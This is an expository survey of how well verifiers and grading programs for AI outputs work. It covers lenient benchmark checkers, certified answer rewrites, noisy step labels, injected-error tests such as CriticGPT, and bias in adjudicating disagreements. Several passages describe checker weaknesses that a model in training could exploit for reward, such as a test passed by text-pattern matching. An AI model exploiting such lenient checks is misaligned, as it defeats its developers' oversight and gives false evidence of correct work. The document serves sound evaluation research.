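Shi and colleagues also criticize OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, for giving some attempts either full marks or none. In one task, an agent compiles a checklist from ten files, and the checking program compares the checklist with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1. The leading model may have made a real mistake, so these scores don't prove the program wrong. The stronger example is a task to schedule a meeting, in which a minor formatting difference can earn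 the same 0 as doing nothing.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official checking programs of several benchmarks with attempts that they knew to be right or wrong. Depending on the benchmark, these included:

- the reference solution, which should pass;
- an attempt that does nothing, which should fail;
- a near-miss, such as the reference solution with one step missing or one value changed, which should fail;
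- an equivalent solution, such as the reference with a harmless extra step, which should pass.

The table shows how many tasks had a defect that the researchers confirmed by running such an attempt. It leaves out tasks they couldn't run properly.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks tested | Tasks with a defect | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 82 | 27 | Accepts wrong work or rejects correct work |
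| τ²-bench | Customer service | 146 | 57 | Accepts a near-miss (33) or can't tell a correct attempt from doing nothing (24) |
| DeepSWE | Software | 106 | 36 | Accepts the reference patch with a part missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 33 | 6 | Accepts defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | 3 | Accepts defective output |

Most of the defects made the programs too lenient. One program in Agents' Last Exam checks a statistical analysis of survival times by searching the script for five text patterns. It accepts a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

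A checking program can also pass this kind of audit and still be weak. Zhang and colleagues examined 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 138 passed. But the only wrong attempts in that audit were an empty patch and the developers' fix with one line removed. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on patches by real agents and rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 251 of the 500 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to write checking programs automatically from the task description, without seeing a solution. Its programs tend to err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The researchers score the programs by agreement with the official ones, after removing attempts where they had found the official verdict wrong. They concede that if an official program is too lenient in a way they missed,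 a generated program that is rightly stricter counts as wrong. The same problem arises with human labels when the verifier is right and the label is wrong.

Undetected leniency can do more harm in training, where developers reward a model whenever a checking program accepts its answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally cannot tell from what they observe during such training whether the program is accepting wrong answers. The reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls, and developers have to audit some answers by other means to notice this.

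Executable checks work much better when they test a precise property. In the 2026 study *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, a model proposes counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a program written for each statement checks them. One of the researchers judged 177 proposals by hand and agreed with 99 of the programs' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. Each program only has to determine whether a specific object is a counterexample, whereas most office documents have no such precise definition of success.

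### Proving that a rejection is wrong

Finding a checking program's errors usually requires someone to decide whether its verdicts were right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this for programs that compare a final answer with an answer key. The method rewrites an answer from the key without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a period after 1/2, and counts an error if the program rejects the rewritten answer. This works even if the key is wrong, because the method tests only whether the program recognizes two forms of the same answer.

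Xin applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four programs. Most of the edits preserved the answer's meaning. The table shows results for only these edits, and only for the kinds that each program is supposed to handle.

| Program | Share of rewrites accepted | Share of rewrites that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string comparison | 95.2% | 100% |
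| Three-stage comparison using SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

The program built on SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed, timed out or couldn't read the answer in 12.7% of cases. The two settings of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under the LaTeX setting, which reads mathematical typesetting code, 93% of the errors came from trivial differences in spacing and punctuation.

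These rates show that a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the grading program's settings. They don't measure how often the programs reject correct answers in practice, because models don't produce all these forms equally often. Certified rewrites could also have caught some of the grading errors that physicists found by hand in PHYBench and similar benchmarks.

The rewrites can reveal only wrongful rejections, so a program that accepted every answer would get a perfect score. To look for wrongful acceptances, Xin made separate edits that change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a whole number. The SymPy program rejected all answers with 1 added when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. That tolerance is reasonable for a measurement but wrong for a problem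 that asks for an exact count.

A similar method could test a verifier that reads whole solutions. If the verifier approves a solution but rejects the same solution after someone consistently renames the variables, one of its verdicts must be wrong. We can't tell which one unless we know whether the solution is correct.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a program that always identifies the right answer can't establish whether the reasoning behind it was sound. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) measured how often correct answers to grade-school word problems came with flawed reasoning. For each of ten models, human raters looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems the model had answered correctly.

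A model trained only on whether its final answers were right made a reasoning error in 19.8% of these solutions. The best model, whose training included worked solutions written by people, did so in 3.4%. The best earlier figure was 14.0%. These rates are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if we counted only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% if we counted errors that either rater saw. For the best model, the same rules give 0% and 6.8%, so the gap between the two models remains under either rule.

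Similar final-answer error rates can hide such differences in reasoning. A third model, trained to imitate the human solutions, got 22.3% of all final answers wrong, about the same as the 23.5% for the model trained on final answers alone. But it made reasoning errors in 11.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 19.8% for the other model, although the raters' ranges for these two figures overlap.

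If a benchmark labels every solution with a right answer as sound, a verifier loses marks each time it correctly finds a reasoning error in one. ProcessBench found that solutions with right answers contain wrong steps more often on harder problems, so the loss is probably larger there.

### Guessing step labels from the outcome

Researchers can also use final answers to label individual steps without human graders. They cut a solution off after the step in question, have a model complete it several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. With K completions, there are two common ways to label the step:

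soft label = (number of completions with the right answer) / K

hard label = "correct" if at least one completion has the right answer, otherwise "incorrect"

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these labels are noisy. One example asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly finds that 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the right answer is 40. If even one completion corrects the mistake, the false step gets the hard label "correct". A correct step is labeled "incorrect" if every completion goes wrong later.

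Generating more completions doesn't solve the problem, because the label measures whether the model can still reach the answer rather than whether the step is right. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer after a correct step on a hard problem, and also a 10% chance of recovering after a wrong step on an easier one. With 8 completions, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the correct step has a 43% chance of being labeled incorrect and the wrong step has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. With 32 completions, the chance of the first error falls to 3%, but the chance of the second rises to 97%.

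Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the completions. They then had a language model identify completions that explicitly corrected the step and stopped counting those as successes. This raised agreement to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

Human error may explain some of the disagreements, but it can't plausibly explain most of them. Even if 10% of the human labels were wrong, the original hard labels would have to be wrong on at least 23% of steps. Labels this noisy are a poor reference for a strong verifier, though they can still be useful for training. Xie and colleagues trained one verifier on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, which they refined further during training. The first verifier's average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4%, and the second's was 57.4%.

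## What do deliberately injected errors measure?

Step labels inferred from final answers are noisy because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Researchers can avoid this by inserting the errors themselves. They take a solution they believe is correct, make one step wrong, record which step they changed, and test whether a verifier finds it.

A correct solution to the cosine problem reduces cos 568° to cos 208°, then uses the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to get cos 152°, so n is 152. To inject an error, we could replace the identity with cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The small language model made this same mistake on its own. We would also have to change the later steps so that the solution ends at 28. If we kept the original ending, a reader could see that something was wrong without knowing any trigonometry.

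The true label of an injected error doesn't depend on anyone noticing it, so the same errors can test both people and verifiers. If experts find 60 of 100 injected errors and a verifier finds 90, the verifier gets credit for all 90, including any that every expert missed.

The test also estimates human recall, h₁, which the earlier correction formulas require, and can show whether the experts and the verifier tend to miss the same errors. If their misses were independent, we would expect the experts to miss about 4 of the 10 errors the verifier missed. If they missed 9, the verifier would be failing mostly on errors that people also miss. These figures are for injected errors and may differ for natural ones.

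### People against models: the CriticGPT study

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads code and comments on its problems, and compared it with ordinary ChatGPT and with the contractors OpenAI paid to review answers for ChatGPT's training.

Contractors added subtle bugs to Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, a function that should create n separate lists instead uses `[[]] * n`, which creates n references to a single list, so changing one changes them all. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

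Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and look things up in manuals. ChatGPT and CriticGPT reviewed the same code.

Contractors saw a description of the bug and compared four critiques side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 (definitely missed this bug) to 7 (definitely included it), and nobody rated their own critique.

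Both models caught substantially more of the injected bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates in a bar chart, without exact percentages. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

The study doesn't show that the models were better than the best programmers, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have outperformed the models. They attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

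A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the injected bug. CriticGPT commented on four passages per answer on average, and both models reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Some of the models' lead may therefore come from guessing more, and a comparison at an equal number of claims would have been fairer. However, the choice of bugs favored people, because the contractors preferred bugs that a model sometimes missed and did not do the same for bugs that people missed.

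### The same critics on natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, using answers that a contractor had originally scored low because of a clear problem in the code. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than on the injected bugs. These preferences also reflect style and general usefulness, so the figure doesn't measure how often CriticGPT caught the bugs.

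The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe than the injected ones, partly because a person had already caught every one of them. This makes the test circular again, since the set can't include natural bugs that people overlooked. The injected bugs avoid this problem but aren't natural. To find out whether a verifier is better than its graders, we would ideally use natural errors that people missed.

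Two smaller experiments in the same paper come closer. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the model reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

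The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which the model had reported a problem, and reading the critique may have led some reviewers to give a lower rating. Still, the 24% is some evidence that the model found natural errors that the first reader had missed.

In the other experiment, the researchers sampled many solutions to hard programming-contest problems and used tests to pair one that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly, because the critic couldn't spot the bugs. Although this critic was weaker than the final CriticGPT, the result suggests that success on injected bugs may not carry over to the errors a model makes at the limit of its ability.

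### More recent comparisons

OpenAI's later code reviewers can search a whole codebase and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested one of them on issues in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious issues even with a small computing budget, and did consistently better on code written by people than on code written by a model. The test measures recall on known natural errors. Trębacz and colleagues point out that it can't show whether any new issues the reviewer reports are real.

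*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) partly updates the human comparison. It is a group of datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on the flaws. Some of the errors are natural. To collect these, the researchers looked for medical questions that models got wrong and had clinicians annotate the answers. Experts wrote other flawed solutions. For the rest, the researchers prompted models to introduce flaws, and experts reviewed the results and sometimes improved or rewrote them. The tests use only samples that experts had marked as reliable, meaning that the question was unambiguous.

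The table shows how often the best model named the error that the expert notes describe. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Dataset | Flawed material | Best model | Baseline | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Natural errors in model answers | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Meta Python650 | Model-written arguments about whether a program is correct | 76.8% | 59.6% | Human experts |
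| CELS Surgery | Model-written answers, annotated by sentence | 81.9% | 84.6% | Majority of three clinicians |
| CELS Lojban | Model-written answers about a constructed language, annotated by sentence | 86.6% | 86.7% | One expert |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Flawed science solutions written by experts | 69.1% | 78.5% | A model that also saw the correct solution |
| Modified TheoremQA | Flawed mathematics solutions written by models | 87.4% | 90.5% | A model that also saw the correct solution |

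In medicine, the best model named the error more than twice as often as a single clinician. But the answers were scored against what other clinicians wrote, so the result measures agreement with people. FindTheFlaws didn't test people on the science and mathematics solutions in the last two rows, where the flaws are deliberate. It therefore supports the view that models can outperform individual experts at finding errors, but it doesn't repeat the CriticGPT comparison on newer models.

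The last two baselines point to another difficulty. Even if the record of an injected error is perfect, someone has to decide whether a flag refers to that error, and the decision can be wrong. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model, both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's in only 78.5% of the science solutions, even though it could compare the two versions line by line. In some cases o3 may have been wrong. In others, it and the expert may have had different but defensible views about where the reasoning first fails, or the language model that compared their descriptions may have misjudged them.

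A test that asks only whether the solution is flawed avoids this, but a verifier can pass it without finding the error. The flaws in these datasets are serious enough to produce a wrong conclusion, so a capable model could solve the problem itself and reject any solution with a different answer. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the flaw. Recchia and colleagues also tested arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in only 40% of these, and the human baseline was 26%.

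### Flags in other places

Injected errors measure a verifier's recall on those errors and very little else. Suppose each of 100 solutions contains one injected error. One verifier finds 80 of them and raises 10 other flags, while another finds 90 and raises 300 other flags. The second has higher recall, but we can't compute either verifier's precision, because each of the other flags may be a false alarm or may point to a natural error in a solution that everyone believed was correct. We would need a further ruling on each flag to tell which it is.

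Adding unaltered solutions as controls helps only if they are correct. If one contains a natural error that nobody noticed, the test again counts a correct finding as a false alarm.

Running the verifier on both the original and altered solutions solves part of the problem. If it flags step 3 in both, it probably hasn't detected the change. If we count an error as caught only when the verifier flags the step in the altered version alone, it can't raise its score by flagging everything. This method requires only the original version of the altered step to be correct, not the whole solution.

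### Tuning a verifier to the test

Developers can also improve a verifier until it finds the injected errors, and then the score no longer measures how well it would find other errors. Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *EnterpriseSynth*, report a clear case involving a verifier that checks requests AI agents would send to services such as GitHub and Stripe. The verifier uses fixed rules, not a language model, to compare each request with the service's published specification.

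The researchers took valid requests and corrupted each in one of four ways: a wrong method, a missing required parameter, an invalid address or a value of the wrong type. At first the verifier detected 57–80% of the corrupted requests. The researchers traced the misses to faults in the rules, in the code that reads specifications and in the program that made the corruptions. After they fixed these faults, the verifier detected 43 of 44 corrupted requests (98%).

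The code that reads specifications had been ignoring parameters defined in a shared section. Once it was fixed to include them, the count of required parameters for GitHub rose from 67 to 1,721. As Thimmaraju and colleagues write, a verifier must be tested on input it should reject as well as on good input.

But the 98% was measured on errors of the same four kinds that guided the repairs. The program that injected the errors also changed in the meantime, so the earlier and later figures come from different tests. Even for these four kinds, one miss in 44 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 12%. The verifier checks only the form of a request, so it would accept a negative charge to a customer's card as long as the value was a number.

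Training can have the same effect as manual repairs. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained injected bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that one version did better relative to ChatGPT on injected bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned not to report kinds of error that were rarer among the injected bugs.

### How realistic are injected errors?

Injected errors might be easier to find than natural ones, more often confined to a single line, or recognizable by their style. The bugs in the CriticGPT study show that they don't have to be easy to find. To check for obvious traces of editing, McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with the code. Small models did this poorly, and larger ones did better. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so they can't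 have relied only on what the detector picked up. The improvement with size is harder to interpret, because larger models may be detecting traces of editing or the bug itself.

Errors that language models inject can be much cruder. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) prompted models to make realistic mistakes. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made errors that no one would plausibly make.

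Filtering can remove such cases but may introduce its own bias. For *MPBench*, a test with questions about images, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and used GPT-4 to remove unreasonable ones. They then discarded cases where Gemini, a Google model, gave the correct and incorrect steps very different scores. This makes the test harder mainly for Gemini and similar models, and Gemini models were among those tested. Three annotators checked 300 samples and agreed more than 95% of the time on whether the inserted errors were valid. That is good evidence that the errors are real, but it doesn't show that they resemble natural ones.

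*AEGIS* tests the resemblance directly. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took successful runs of systems in which several AI agents work together, and had a language model interfere with one or more of the agents by changing an agent's instructions or replacing its output. The interference followed 14 types of failure that other researchers had identified in more than 150 real runs. Kong and colleagues kept only the 9,533 runs that then failed.

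Three experts who didn't know the recorded labels classified the failures in 100 of these runs. They agreed with the labels at a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with one another at 0.85, so the recorded labels were about as reliable as a fourth expert's would be.

To test whether the injected failures were realistic, the researchers converted each run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared each dataset's average. The injected runs were 0.521 from one set of real failures and 0.398 from another, and the two real sets were 0.490 apart. By this measure, the injected failures differ from real ones about as much as the two sets of real ones differ from each other.

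This evidence is weaker than it looks because the numbers summarize an entire run, and most of a run is the task and the agents' ordinary conversation. An injected run could closely resemble a real one overall even if the error itself were quite unnatural.

The training results also suggest that injected failures differ from real ones. Kong and colleagues trained models on the injected failures and tested them on Who&When, a set of real failures with human labels. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 score for naming the faulty agent rose from 35.8% to 76.5% on injected failures, but only from 49.9% to 51.1% on real ones. Qwen3-8B gained 43 points on injected failures and 18 on real ones, so some of the skill transferred. With more than two passes through the training data, scores kept rising on the injected failures but fell on the real ones. Kong and colleagues conclude that the model was then learning the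 style of the injected data.

### Matching the errors but missing the context

Wu, Kapur and colleagues matched natural errors much more closely, but the results still didn't transfer. They wanted to teach small models to detect and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They studied the mistakes such models make, such as failing to carry a digit, and wrote a program to inject similar ones. They then trained the models on solutions in which a wrong step is followed by a statement that it was wrong and then the correct step.

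To check how well injected errors match natural ones in multiplication, they collected 100 natural errors from each of three models and, for each error, generated 10,000 injected errors at the same place in the solution. At least one of the 10,000 was identical to the natural error in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then cut solutions off just after an error and recorded whether the trained model noticed it.

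| Model and task | Injected errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The Gemma 3 result is more informative than the Sudoku result, which is the most dramatic. The injected errors covered 99% of Gemma 3's natural errors, and a test based on the injected errors would still have overstated its recall by 63 points. The researchers compared injected and natural errors only for multiplication, so the injected Sudoku errors may have been less realistic.

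Wu and colleagues attribute this to context. Their program put errors in randomly chosen steps, whereas a model makes a particular error where its own calculation goes wrong. If it repeats the calculation to check the step, it may get the same wrong result. Qwen2.5 sometimes wrote that it had made a multiplication mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

This limits what we can achieve by adjusting for the types of error. Suppose that 70% of the injected errors in a test are wrong signs and 30% are missing cases, and that a verifier finds 95% of the first kind and 50% of the second. Its recall is 81.5%. If only 20% of natural errors are wrong signs and the rest are missing cases, we can reweight the two rates:

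0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

This is a better estimate, but it assumes that a natural missing case is as easy to find as an injected one. In the multiplication experiment, that kind of assumption failed even for identical errors. The natural shares also have to come from errors that somebody found.

The models in this experiment were small, and they were looking for errors made by closely related models. A verifier built on a different model may not miss the same errors. The risk of missing errors is greatest when the same model, or a similar one, writes and checks the solutions, which is common in practice.

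### What would make an injected set credible?

The first requirement is that the original step was right and the altered step is wrong. A changed step can still be valid, for example if the new formula is equivalent to the old one. A counterexample, a failing test or a formal refutation in Lean can establish the error without relying on a reader's judgment.

The researchers should also check whether verifiers flag steps because they were edited. The person or program that injected the errors could rewrite other steps without making them wrong, by changing the wording or using a different valid identity. If a verifier flags these harmless edits more often than untouched steps, it probably catches some injected errors by detecting traces of editing. A detector trained to recognize tampering is a less clear test, because it may detect the errors themselves.

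Several people or models should write the errors, and at least some kinds of error should stay hidden from the verifier's developers until the final test. Researchers who want difficult errors shouldn't choose them by what one of the competing verifiers misses. When they compare people with verifiers, they should report how much time each had, which tools each used, and how many flags each raised. Whoever matches flags to errors shouldn't know where the flags came from.

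None of this shows that injected errors are as hard to find as natural ones. To test that, researchers need to run the same verifiers on a smaller set of confirmed natural errors and compare the verifiers' recall and ranking on the two sets. It is better to use natural errors that careful readers missed and that came to light in some other way, like the faulty step that Google DeepMind's formalization project exposed in Zeilberger's published proof. Errors that reviewers caught at once are a poor choice because they are probably the easy ones.

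## Can experts settle the disagreements?

Before natural errors that careful readers missed can go into a test set, somebody has to notice them. A strong verifier can help, because it will sometimes reject a step that people accepted. The obvious next move is adjudication, a further ruling on the items where the verifier and the human label disagree:

1. Run the verifier on a labeled test set and list every item on which its verdict differs from the human label.
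2. Ask an expert to decide which side is right on each of those items.
3. Change the label wherever the expert sides with the verifier.
4. Score the verifier again on the corrected labels.

If the expert rules well, the labels do get better. The new score, however, is biased in the verifier's favor.

### Why medical statisticians advise against it

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. Patients whose new and old test results conflict take a third test, the "resolver", and its result replaces that of the old test. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference. They report that statisticians typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

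Verifier B shows where the bias comes from. B mostly repeats its graders' verdicts, so its F1 is 94.4% against their labels but only 83.2% against the truth. The table sorts the same 1,000 solutions by whether B and the humans agreed.

| Verdicts | Solutions | Truly flawed | Reviewed by the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 255 | 230 | No |
| Both pass | 715 | 55 | No |
| Only the humans flag | 20 | 10 | Yes |
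| Only B flags | 10 | 5 | Yes |

Suppose the expert never makes a mistake. The expert decides 15 of the 30 conflicts in B's favor: 5 flaws the humans missed and 10 sound solutions they wrongly flagged. The corrected labels mark 270 solutions as flawed, and 260 of B's 265 flags match them. B's apparent F1 rises to 97.2%. Its true F1 is still 83.2%, because the expert never sees the 55 flaws that both B and the humans missed or the 25 sound solutions that both flagged.

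The score can't fall under this procedure, because a ruling for the verifier turns a conflict into an agreement and no ruling does the reverse. An expert who decided by tossing a coin would side with B on about 15 of the 30 conflicts, which would again raise B's score to about 97%. A higher score after adjudication is therefore not evidence that the verifier was right.

The scores also depend on which verifier's conflicts the expert reviews. On the labels corrected from B's conflicts, the perfect verifier A has an F1 of 86.0%, 11 points below B. If the expert had reviewed A's 95 conflicts instead, the expert would have found every wrong label, and A would score 100% and B 83.2%.

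The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, gives special attention to discrepant resolution in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The FDA wrote the guidance partly because using a new test's own results to decide who has the disease biases a study. B's verdicts have the same influence when they determine which labels the expert may change. The bias stays the same however many patients a study includes.

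When researchers can't apply the best available reference to everyone, the FDA suggests applying it to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. They then have to weight the results, because the usual formulas would be biased. For B, the expert might also review 100 of the 255 solutions that both sides flagged and 100 of the 715 that both passed. On average, about 10 of the first 100 would be sound and about 8 of the second 100 would be flawed. Scaling these results up to the full groups brings B's estimated F1 back to about 83%. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 100 could easily put the number of shared misses at 20 or 90 instead of 55.

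Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are more cautious about such modified versions and want more research on whether they remove the bias. Their caution is compatible with the FDA's suggestion, which assumes that the additional reference is the best one available and treats its result as the truth. In practice, a resolver is often another imperfect test. If the expert has the same blind spots as B and the graders, checking a sample of agreements won't reveal them either.

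### What the conflicts do establish

A review of conflicts can still answer a narrower question, which is whether the verifier is more accurate than its graders. If the only verdicts are "flawed" and "sound", two sides that agree are either both right or both wrong. Those items add equally to both accuracies and cancel out when we subtract one from the other:

verifier's accuracy − humans' accuracy = (conflicts the verifier wins − conflicts the humans win) / number of items

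Verifier B is right in 15 of its 30 disagreements with the graders and wrong in the other 15, so it is as accurate as they are, and both are right on 90.5% of the solutions. Verifier A is right in all 95 of its disagreements with the graders, so it is 9.5 points more accurate than they are.

This makes adjudication more useful than its reputation in medicine suggests. Reliable rulings on only the cases where the verifier and the human labels disagree could show that the verifier is more accurate than the people who labeled its test set. They can't show how accurate either side is, and the formula doesn't apply to F1 or to the location of the first error, where the two sides can disagree and both be wrong. The result also depends entirely on the quality of the rulings.

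### Rulings by people and rulings by models

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), people ruled on disagreements between two language models, not between a model and a human label. The team revised Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and published the result as Omni-MATH-2. They then had the two models compare GPT-5's final answers with the answer key on 4,181 of the problems. One was Omni-Judge, which Omni-MATH's creators had trained for this purpose, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

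Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 answers. Two mathematicians with PhD-level training, both among the paper's authors, reviewed 100 of these. They set aside 14 because the reference answer was wrong or incomplete or the problem was badly posed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it failed to see that two expressions were equal. If the sample is representative, GPT-5 mini graded GPT-5's answers about 6 percentage points more accurately than Omni-Judge did.

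That doesn't make GPT-5 mini a reliable grader. In the same study, some Omni-MATH problems refer to an image that the dataset doesn't include. On 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, and the researchers confirmed that it did. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27, so a review of only the cases where the two judges disagreed would have covered one of the 28. The researchers found the others because they had gone through the problems themselves, regardless of whether the judges disagreed.

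In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (August 2026) used a model as the adjudicator. The study tested inexpensive models as judges of 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had graded from 0 to 7, with a 6 or 7 counting as a pass. When a proof needed the approval of all three judges to pass, the judges disagreed with the human graders on 121 proofs. They passed 45 that the graders had failed and failed 76 that the graders had passed.

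Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the disputed proofs again without seeing the earlier grades. Its grades agreed with the judges on 18 and with the human graders on 22.

| Type of conflict | All conflicts | Ruled on by GPT-5.5 | For the judges | For the human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges pass, human fails | 45 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Judges fail, human passes | 76 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The sample covers more than half of the first type of conflict but only a fifth of the second. If we weight the two types by their true numbers, GPT-5.5 would agree with the judges on about 48% of all 121 conflicts. By the formula above, the judges and the human graders would be almost equally accurate. But 18 out of 40 is also about what coin tosses would produce, and the sample is too small to rule out a clear advantage for either side.

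Grayzel does not treat GPT-5.5's rulings as the truth, with good reason, because GPT-5.5 is itself a verifier with a substantial error rate. On another set of proofs, discussed below, it rejected about a fifth of the valid ones and accepted more than a quarter of the invalid ones. It may have done better on the olympiad proofs in Grayzel's study, where it had reference solutions that it lacked on the other set. Still, its errors are likely to overlap with those of the judges it was ruling on.

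Models also made the rulings in *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), which presents a system of the same name that either certifies an answer or declines to. The system rewrites a solution as a series of states, each a list of what the solution has established so far. Language models then check whether a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem justifies each change between states. On 185 questions from a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key and nine contradicted it.

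A panel of four OpenAI and Anthropic models voted on the nine conflicts twice, once with anonymous answers and once with each answer labeled as Theoria's or the key's. A verdict needed three votes. The panel favored Theoria both times on two conflicts and the key both times on one. The other six remained ambiguous.

"Ambiguous" covers several situations. On one question, all four models voted both times that neither answer was clearly right, which suggests a problem with the question. On another, the models split two against two over which answer was right. On two more, the outcome depended on whether the panel knew the sources of the answers. Theoria won one only when the answers were anonymous, and the other only when the sources were labeled. The verdict therefore changed in two of nine cases, though Saldivar and Slivinski consider the effect of the source labels minimal, and some of the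 change may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model.

Theoria's score depends on how these cases are counted. If only matches with the key count as right, 91.4% of the certified answers are right. The paper also reports a "favorable" figure of 100%, which also counts an answer as right if graders found its dispute with the key defensible. That includes the answer in the case that the panel twice decided for the key. Under the panel's verdicts, the figure is 93.3% if all six ambiguous cases count against Theoria and 99.0% if they all count for it. Nobody reviewed the 96 certified answers that matched the key.

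### Errors of fact and differences of standard

Many conflicts over proofs are about conventions rather than whether a statement is true. When GPT-5.5 explained its rulings in Grayzel's study, it typically accepted the broad argument and based its decision on one technical point, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A more capable adjudicator can't resolve a disagreement about convention by thinking harder.

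Some conflicts came from the grading scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give a mostly correct proof with a gap either a 1 or a 6, and a 6 is a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the human graders failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges and graders may have agreed closely about what was wrong with these proofs. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the human graders that such a proof should fail, it still graded the proof much lower than they did, giving a 0 or a 1 that was on average 2.9 points away from the human grade.

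In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate serious errors from minor ones when they collected their labels. Their test of verifiers has 888 model-written proofs at the level of university courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end, past the first error, and distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, which a small correction can fix. Under this rule, a proof with only recoverable errors can still be valid, and a verifier that rejects it for a notation slip is wrong.

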